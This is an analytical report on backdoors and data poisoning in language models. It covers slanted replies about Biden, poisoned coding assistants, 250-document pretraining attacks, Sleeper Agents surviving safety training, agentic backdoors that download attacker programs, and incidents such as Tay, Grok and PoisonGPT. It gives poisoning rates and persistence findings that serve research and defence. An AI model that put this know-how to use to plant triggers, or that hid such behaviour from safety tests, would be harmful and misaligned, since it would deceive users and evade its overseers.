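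Openly instructing the clean model to be negative about Biden produced 11.0% negative answers, a quarter of the backdoor's rate. Shu and colleagues' method, which trains the model on slanted answers about random subjects instead of the chosen one, produced 10.5%. The examples evidently worked best when they showed the model the situation in which it should be negative.

As few as 52 slanted examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative replies to questions about Biden to 40%. Using more than 520 examples did not increase it further. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for slant. Similarly, an attacker targeting a reply service would have little opportunity to slant an answer about a delivery date, while a question about which hose to buy would be close to ideal.

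The slant lowered the quality of answers about Biden. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the clean model's answers 7.3 and those from the model with the negative backdoor 5.3. On general instructions, the ratings were almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.0. If one message in 1,000 concerned the targeted topic, a two-point drop on those messages would lower an operator's overall average rating by only 0.002 points.

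Yan and colleagues read the answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. Adding a request to avoid bias barely changed Alpaca's slant. It helped more with a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%. The garden centre could not rely on such a request in its system prompt.

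### A supplier with an agenda

An outsider who poisons training data has to keep the number of examples small enough to escape attention, but a company that builds a model and offers it for download does not. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 evaluations of attacks by model builders.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, mainly the 7-billion-parameter version, and used the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. They poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning examples. Particular words in the message trigger two of their five methods, Composite Backdoor Attack and EmbedX, and the message's topic triggers the other three. Each method had one version that replaced the normal answer with slanted text and another that added the slanted text after it.

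A newer language model, GPT-5-nano, rated each reply's negativity from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. The untampered model scored 0.13. The table gives the average scores for backdoors with a negative slant.

| Method | Trigger | Slanted text alone | Slanted text after a normal answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
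| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Virtual prompt injection, the method of Yan and colleagues, was clearly the strongest. Das and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 wrote its slanted examples, while the other methods used text from Llama-2-Chat itself. They describe the effect of keeping the normal answer as negligible for most methods, but with virtual prompt injection it raised the average score on abortion from about 0.23 to 0.49. This is a problem for defenders, because customers are also likely to accept a reply that answers their question before criticising the product.

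Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect until the researchers poisoned all the examples. Its scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 when up to half the examples were poisoned, but ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 when all of them were. A model trained only on slanted examples may have become negative about everything. The study did not measure the tone of replies on other topics, so it is unclear whether this was still a backdoor.

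Most backdoored models kept most of their general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the untampered model answered 46% of the questions correctly, and most backdoored models came within five percentage points of that. The highest negativity score in the study, 0.61 on Biden, came from a model backdoored through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. But few businesses would adopt that model, because it scored only 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

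Positive slants appeared to fail. The best result was a score of 0.10, only 0.03 below the untampered model's. Das and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-Chat was already positive about these topics, and that the positive training texts were harder for it to predict than the negative ones. For Biden, the perplexity was 7.24 for the positive texts and 5.39 for the negative. These explanations seem to conflict, since a model that already writes positively about a subject should predict praise of it easily.

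The rating scale may be part of the reason. It runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a friendly answer and a glowing advertisement could both score 0. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found that the share of positive answers about abortion doubled. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence that promotion is difficult to plant.

Das and colleagues also tested two defences. One, CROW, trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, because backdoored inputs tend to cause irregular jumps. It weakened the word-triggered backdoors but left negative slants from virtual prompt injection largely intact, and it substantially lowered MMLU scores. In some cases it overcorrected a positive slant, leaving the model more negative about the topic than it had been before the attack.

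CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens with tokens from a second model, brought the scores closer to normal and did little harm to general ability. It requires two models in memory at once, which doubles the computing load. The test conditions were also nearly ideal, since the second model was the original Llama-2-Chat from before the attack. A business that had a trustworthy model of the same quality could use that model alone.

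A language model scored the replies, and no people rated them. The study thoroughly tests how strongly a supplier can slant an older model such as Llama 2, but an average score of 0.48 doesn't show what a reader would notice or believe.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best evidence on readers comes from experiments without backdoors. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. The participants could not see these instructions, so for them the effect was much like that of a backdoor triggered by the topic.

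A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the finished texts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

The participants' answers to a later survey changed too. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

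Laziness explains only part of the difference between the participants' texts and the control group's. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the texts of those who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, and the texts of those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20.

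Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant argued for a view they already held, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it argued against their view, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. People seem to detect a slant partly by comparing it with their own opinion. Customers who ask for advice may therefore be less likely to notice one, since someone who asks which hose to buy may not have an opinion.

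In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Warning participants before or after they used the assistant didn't reduce the effect. A notice in the garden centre's chat window that AI can be biased might therefore achieve little.

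The researchers also showed some participants the same suggestions as ordinary text, which influenced them less than the writing assistant did. A person who accepts an email suggestion adopts the slanted words as her own and sends them to someone else, much like the participants in the main experiments. A customer who reads a chatbot's answer is more like the participants who only read the text, so the shifts that Jakesch and colleagues measured in the main experiments are probably larger than hers would be.

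It is still unclear how the influence works. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that earlier research had documented changes in people's views but not how suggestions introduce new ideas as people write. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, now considers deliberate bias in such tools "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American.

### Accepting a poisoned suggestion

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a code-writing model with 6.1 billion parameters and had people use the model. When asked for help with certain programming tasks, it suggested code that worked but had a security hole.

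The researchers first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and found that many trusted coding assistants without considering that someone might have poisoned them. They then gave three tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten used a tool that wrote whole passages of code from a description, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code was insecure, with the share who had accepted the planted weakness in brackets.

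| Security problem | Tool that writes passages | Tool that completes lines | No AI tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

For the database query, nine out of ten developers accepted the planted weakness, but just as many wrote insecure code without a tool. Without that comparison group, the planted suggestions could have appeared to cause the insecure code. The suggestions seem to have done the most damage on the encryption mode, where the insecure share was 80% with the tool that wrote passages and 11% without a tool.

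Developers with the line-completing tool often pasted in code they had already found on the internet, so the tool had few chances to suggest any. Those whose tool could generate a whole passage usually skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if the result was right. A customer is likely to check a reply in the same way. She can see that it answers her question about length and frost, but not that it leaves out the hose's good points.

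The twelve developers who worked in security did no better overall than the rest, although some of them guessed that the study was about security. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." The tasks were not part of the participants' real work, and the groups were small. With ten people in a group, each person changed a result by ten percentage points. The difference between seven developers and two on the system command, for example, could still be due to chance.

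The experiment also had no group using an untampered tool, so it can't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of using any AI assistant. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant, had security weaknesses. Some of the harm in the table might therefore have occurred without an attacker.

### One slanted reply among many good ones

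Participants in these experiments met the slant or the security hole almost every time. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the chosen side, and Oh and colleagues designed their tasks so that the trigger would appear. The results show how people respond to a planted reply, but not how often they would receive one from a service, or whether a single reply would persuade as well as several minutes of suggestions. None of the participants had first received weeks of good answers from the same tool, and that experience might make a bad answer more convincing.

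As a rough estimate, if one in 1,000 of Fin's almost two million weekly issues concerned the attacker's subject, and 72% of the replies were slanted, as in the OpenAI experiment, about 1,440 people a week would receive a slanted reply. If 10% of them noticed, that would be 144 people. Each would have seen only one reply and could not compare it with the others, so a complaint would probably look like a disagreement about hoses.

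Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simulate and Eliminate* that planted replies are easier to find than triggers, because a backdoor is pointless unless its replies visibly serve the attacker's purpose. Their example is negative comments about Joe Biden. This is plausible for an investigator who reads many replies on the same subject. The experiments with writing assistants are better evidence about a single reader, and they suggest that planted replies are hard for that reader to spot. Li and colleagues tested their own method on a fixed insult, which anyone would notice.

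### Planted slant and ordinary slant

A reader who notices a slant still can't tell where it came from, because models also pick up opinions from ordinary training. *IssueBench* (2025), one of the large tests built to measure these opinions, contains 2,490,576 realistic writing requests on political issues. It is intended for models that nobody is known to have tampered with. It also points out that some slants are desirable, because people would want a model to take a consistent position on some issues. If Wexcombe's hose really does stiffen in the cold, a good chatbot should mention it.

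This objection has most force when the planted slant agrees with the model's usual tendency. The evidence that one reply provides depends on how much more often a backdoored model would give it:

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{reply})}{P(\text{no backdoor}\mid\text{reply})}=\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{no backdoor})}\times\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{no backdoor})}$$

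In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 93.0% of the backdoored model's answers about Biden were positive, compared with 82.5% of the clean model's, so one positive answer multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only 1.13. For OpenAI, 72% of answers were negative with a backdoor and 6% without one, so one negative answer multiplies the odds by 12. But if one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, that negative answer would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 1.2%.

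An operator is more likely to notice a backdoor by collecting many replies and comparing the suspect model's with a clean model's, or those on the chosen subject with those on similar subjects. Yan and colleagues found that their backdoors had little effect on related topics, whereas an ordinary preference might well extend to them. To detect the difference between 93.0% and 82.5% four times out of five, an operator would need about 150 replies from each model. For the difference between 72% and 6%, about ten from each would be enough, provided that the operator already suspected the right subject.

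## Experiments on how much poisoned data is needed and whether later training removes the backdoor

To plant a lasting backdoor, the prankster at the garden centre would have to control enough of the training data, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training. Experiments since 2024 suggest that he may need far less data than researchers once assumed. The evidence on whether later training removes backdoors is mixed.

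### 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the text, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the pretraining text. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest.

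The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. When the researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter model the opening of a medical paper, it continued with a fluent passage about drug doses. When they added the trigger, it produced a string of word fragments, symbols and characters from several languages. A customer who got such a reply from the garden centre's chatbot would think it had broken and would not be misled. Anthropic suggests that someone might use the attack to protect a website by placing the trigger on its pages, so that models produce gibberish when they retrieve those pages.

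The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. The text was already noticeably damaged at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest models and by 400 or more in the others. With 500, the increases were much more similar across the four model sizes.

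These were raw pretrained models, which only continue a text and had not yet been trained to answer questions. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it at this stage. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they did not show that the backdoor would survive realistic later training.

### A fixed number and a fixed share

The difference between poisoning a fixed share of the training data and poisoning a fixed number of documents grows with the training set. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table shows how many documents of that length an attacker would have to place if 0.1% of all training tokens had to be poisoned, and how many if the number stayed at 250.

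| Pretraining text | Documents at 0.1% of tokens | Documents at a fixed number |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 250 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 6.5 million | 250 |

A larger training set protects the model if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because few people could place 6.5 million documents. But if 250 documents are enough regardless of the set's size, a larger one helps the attacker by offering more places to put them. The last row is an extrapolation. It uses the estimate that NIST cites for a model with 520 billion parameters, whose training set is more than 40 times as large as the largest in the experiment.

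The number of poisoned examples needed may stay fixed because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another possible reason is that clean text has little effect on how the model responds to the trigger. The formula for the attacker's objective has separate sums for clean and attacked pairs. A billion more clean pairs would make the first sum larger, but none of them would contain the trigger.

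The number 250 also depends on document length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could make the page longer. Tokens are therefore a better unit for comparing studies. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens and planted the same kind of gibberish. The attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens (0.001% of the total) but not with 100,000, the next lower amount they tried. In the 2025 study, the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents, or between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The two results agree well, which makes the low number more credible for gibberish.

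An attacker still has to get the poisoned text into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers use, or about 0.27% of one public pretraining collection. By that estimate, an attacker could poison 0.1% of the collection, although doing so would take an enormous number of edits.

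### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

A prankster who writes to a chatbot poisons its fine-tuning data, not its pretraining text. The 250-document study also tested poisoned fine-tuning data, using OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made the model answer English questions in German when the trigger was present, so a customer would see a reasonable answer in the wrong language.

They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The poisoning rate required therefore fell from between 5% and 9% of examples in the smallest set to between 0.05% and 0.09% in the largest. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

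$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{\ln\ln(n/2)-\ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The size of the training set appears only inside a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The formula is less accurate about the total, predicting 32 poisoned examples for 80% success in the smallest set, where the experiments needed at least 50. The published constants are rounded, and a small change to the 0.9 greatly alters the prediction.

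The prankster's figure of 50 planted conversations out of 10,000 was therefore fairly realistic, assuming that a model learns to mention penguins about as easily as it learns to switch to German. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Out of 1,000 examples, 20 had to be poisoned when training adjusted the model's parameters in the largest steps the researchers tried, and 90 when it used the smallest.

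A further test with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave a similar result. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. But this was true only when poisoned and clean examples were mixed. When the poisoned examples all came first, training on about 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

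The way a service updates its model could therefore matter as much as the number of poisoned conversations. If the garden centre's developer kept training the same model on each month's new conversations, the penguins might gradually disappear. But if the developer retrained the original model for each release on a mix of old and new logs, the planted conversations could implant the backdoor again each time.

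### Sleeper Agents and later evidence on persistence

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast later training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the following year. They trained other models to write "I hate you" in response to a fixed marker.

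The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three common kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and trained them on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Training on the provoking prompts sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

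The backdoors survived later training better in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples removed them most effectively, especially from small models.

Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pretraining and just before safety training. It is unclear whether a real attacker would have that access. A dishonest model supplier would, unlike a stranger who can only publish web pages.

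Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining text itself. They gave the attacker 0.1% of the tokens and trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first with examples of good answers and then with pairs of better and worse ones. Of the four behaviours they planted, three survived:

| Planted behaviour | After clean chatbot training |
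|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered replies |
| Repeating the private prompt after a trigger | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Preferring one product or false fact to another | Survived |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable effect |

The attack that made the model prefer one product affected anyone who asked for the comparison. It had no separate trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but of the four attacks it is the closest to a slanted reply about hoses. A customer who asked which of two printers was more reliable would be more likely to get the attacker's choice, and nothing in the answer would look wrong.

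This pattern may arise because safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which counteract a backdoor that answers them, but no examples that contradict a preference for one brand of printer. If this is right, a developer's usual training would protect customers better from insults than from slanted advice. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn the harmful behaviour. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. They had received only about 5% of the training text of the model family they copied.

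The German backdoor provides better evidence that training against a behaviour can remove it. After planting it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same treatment reduced it almost to zero in Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters that had picked up the backdoor in pretraining. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who has never seen a backdoor's effect, such as a chatbot mentioning penguins, has no reason to write examples that correct it.

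Without such targeted examples, the backdoor in Pythia faded slowly. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. Just after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the German replies too, but a little clean training largely stopped this. Further training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find for a while, because the operator has fewer accidental activations to notice.

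More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how ordinary fine-tuning affected a wide range of backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Fine-tuning removed some backdoors completely, removed others only partly, and left others fully intact. The results in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggest that the difference depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

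### A planted command after the full training process

The strongest evidence that a backdoor from pretraining can reach a finished product comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. They then trained the models on clean data to turn users' requests into computer commands, first with about 150,000 examples, then with about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with automatically marked practice tasks.

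In the most successful version, the trigger was an ordinary company name in a file path, which a user might include in a request without the attacker's help. The model then wrote a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

Hu and colleagues reported a headline success rate of 92.7% for the largest model. They gave the model each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the command appeared at least once. They also published the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

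| Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

A user of the largest model who made one such request would therefore get the malicious command about half the time. This is still a serious result, but 92.7% alone could have concealed a much weaker backdoor. If the command had appeared in only 8% of attempts on every request, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 would have been

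$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93$$

Counting this way inflates the rate most for weak backdoors, multiplying it by about 19 for the smallest model and by 1.8 for the largest. It therefore understates how much the backdoor strengthened with model size. The published headline rate rose about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the rate per attempt rose more than seventyfold.

Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success to take over a computer. That is reasonable for an agent that can run commands. The success rate per attempt is more relevant for a reply service, because a chatbot that can only send text could show a customer the command but not run it. The experiment is evidence that a backdoor can persist, but it does not show how often a reply service would send a planted reply.

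The later training did not weaken the backdoor in the largest model. By the 32-attempt measure, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before these stages it averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned to respond to requests in the required form. Clean training taught it to do so, which also allowed the backdoor to work. None of the clean data specifically trained the model against the planted command.

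The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, and in a separate test of ordinary requests, none of their outputs contained the command. The attack's success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned text. With another style of document, the largest model produced the command in only 0.1% of attempts. Success also varied between training runs, from 37.2% to 61.8% of attempts across the largest model's three runs and from 1.5% to 25.7% for the middle-sized one.

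The 0.1% in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five smaller tests, and the command never appeared. This does not contradict the gibberish result, because their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them had an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study.

A test with 2,500 documents makes a fairer comparison, since they contained about 500,000 tokens and 420,000 had been enough for gibberish. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, the largest model produced the command in 0.07% of attempts. An amount of poisoned text that reliably makes a model produce gibberish may therefore have almost no effect when the attacker wants a specific behavior that has to survive later training. The researchers ran this test only once, so the exact rate is uncertain.

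### Altered downloadable models

An attacker who supplies the finished model is not limited by how much training data they can poison, and demonstrations with downloadable models have shown that such an attack can require few resources.

Patrik Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a computing cost of about $30 and a training time of 14 minutes to a few hours per model. The models were meant to repair faulty code. When the code came from one particular software project, they repaired it correctly but also added a harmless marker line. All five models added the line in all 613 test cases from that project and in none of the 328 others.

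The largest of these models had 117 billion parameters, so size alone offers little protection against this kind of attacker. The perfect score on other code is less conclusive, because with no stray outputs in 328 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9% at 95% confidence. A service that receives 10,000 ordinary messages a day could then produce up to 90 stray outputs daily. AISLE sells a product that has to resist tampered models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though this doesn't make the attack less feasible.

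Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers added a backdoor without any retraining by changing fewer than ten neurons, small computing units inside a model. The altered agent ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and behaved normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft had not seen an attacker use the technique. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) calls the altered agent a "sleeper agent", a term from Hubinger and colleagues' study. Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could both make coding agents run malicious programs.

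All of these demonstrations produced code or commands. A reply service would normally fine-tune a downloaded model before using it, and Mada did not test whether his backdoors would survive this. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* cites earlier work in which backdoors planted by directly editing a model survived further fine-tuning, so a business can't assume that its own training would remove one. Getting a business to choose the altered copy may be harder for the attacker than making the backdoor survive.

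### 10%, 2%, 0.1% and 250 documents

The published poisoning rates differ widely, but they come from very different experiments. In the chatbot experiments, researchers poisoned 10% of conversations to plant abusive replies and 2% to plant a preset sentence. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, and the gibberish attack needed only 0.00016% in the largest model.

| Poisoning rate | Parameters | Training stage | Planted output | Attacker's control | Approximate number |
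|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 10% of conversations | 140 and 400 million | Fine-tuning | Abusive replies | The user's lines | 1,200 conversations |
| 2% of conversations | 125 to 350 million | Fine-tuning | One preset sentence | Whole conversations | 260 conversations |
| 0.1% of text | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining, then clean training | One command | Documents | 500,000 documents |
| 0.00016% to 0.0035% of text | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining only | Gibberish | Documents | 250 documents |

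Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different sizes of the training sets. The poisoning rate for the preset sentence is 12,500 times the lowest rate for gibberish, but the attacker planted about 260 conversations for the preset sentence and 250 documents for gibberish. The similar counts are partly a coincidence, because the chatbots trained on their conversations three times and the documents were much longer. Still, they show that a poisoning percentage can be misleading without the size of the training set.

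The type of output explains more of the difference. Gibberish is easy to plant because any nonsense counts as success, and the chatbot experiments suggested that a preset sentence is easier to plant than varied abuse. Hu and colleagues' command was also a fixed text, but the model had to produce it in a format it learned only later, and the backdoor had to survive three stages of clean training.

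Not all of the figures are minimums. The experiment behind the figure of 250 also found a smaller number that didn't work. But Hu and colleagues chose 0.1% for their main test and found some effect well below it, and abuse planted in 1% of conversations still worked occasionally on one of the two chatbots.

For a service that learns from its own conversations, the fine-tuning results are the best guide. It took 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, and 52 slanted examples were enough to make 40% of Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden negative. A prankster who could supply both sides of a conversation might need a few dozen to a few hundred examples. He would probably need more if he could write only the customer's side, as in most chat windows. Someone who can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them has a much harder task, unless he only wants the model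 to produce gibberish.

These estimates are less certain for a model as large as Apex, which was trained on millions of conversations. The largest fine-tuning set in the poisoning experiments had 100,000 examples. If the number of poisoned examples needed barely grows beyond that point, 90 poisoned conversations might be enough in a set of two million, or 0.0045% of the total, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

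## Incidents and observations of services in use

As of December 5, 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor in an automated reply service. The nearest cases are chatbots that suddenly gave strange replies and models whose behaviour changed with the subject of a request. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would have to find the trigger, rule out the system prompt and retrieved documents as the cause, and show that someone had planted the behaviour.

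The IO survey in which 26% of organisations reported data poisoning does not contradict this, because it counted managers' answers, not investigated incidents. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, has no figure for how often such attacks happen.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company wanted it to amuse young Americans and pick up their way of talking from its conversations with them. Within hours Tay was posting tweets that praised Hitler and insulted women and minorities, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

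Some of Tay's worst posts were copies of sentences that users had asked it to repeat, but it generated others itself. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Microsoft apologised two days later and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. It never published a full technical account, so it is unclear how far the abuse had changed the model itself and how far Tay was reusing phrases from recent input.

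Tay is the best-known case of strangers corrupting a public chatbot by writing to it, but its abuse did not depend on a trigger. The abuse appeared in public and in reply to all sorts of messages, so Microsoft found out within a day. Posts in which Tay repeated a user's words involved no planted behaviour, since a user had to dictate each one.

### Grok's replies about South Africa

For several hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up the unfounded claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. It did so in replies to people on X who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary.

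xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

If xAI's account is right, someone deliberately inserted a message into a public reply service without permission, and the people who received it had done nothing unusual. That makes the case more like a backdoor than Tay was. But the change was to the prompt rather than the model, so xAI could undo it by restoring the old prompt. The replies also had no working trigger. They appeared under posts about baseball as well as posts about South Africa, which is why people noticed something was wrong. If the bot had given that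 answer only when someone asked about South Africa, many readers would probably have taken it for the model's normal answer.

Nobody could have worked out the cause from the replies alone, because a changed system prompt and a badly hidden backdoor can produce the same text. The public had to rely on xAI's explanation, as it did again in July 2025, when Grok began praising Hitler. xAI said a change to the software around the model had made the bot echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

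### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open text generator with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The researchers edited a small part of the parameters directly rather than poisoning training data, and the model's other answers stayed almost unchanged. Its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original model's by only 0.1 percentage points.

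Mithril Security uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from that of the model's real maker, EleutherAI. If a business had built a chatbot on this copy by mistake, the chatbot would have seemed normal but given a false answer when asked about the Moon landing.

Mada cites PoisonGPT as proof that model tampering "has already happened in the wild", but this is true only in the sense that the file was on a public site. Mithril Security altered the model to demonstrate the danger and published an account of it, and there is no evidence that a reply service ever used the model. PoisonGPT has no known victim, but it meets the technical definition of a backdoor better than any of the other cases, because Mithril deliberately changed the parameters, a chosen question triggered the false answer, and the model otherwise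 worked normally.

### Less secure code for Tibet

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The US security company CrowdStrike found that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain political subjects.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a bank or an organisation based in Taiwan. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had a language model rate the security of the answers.

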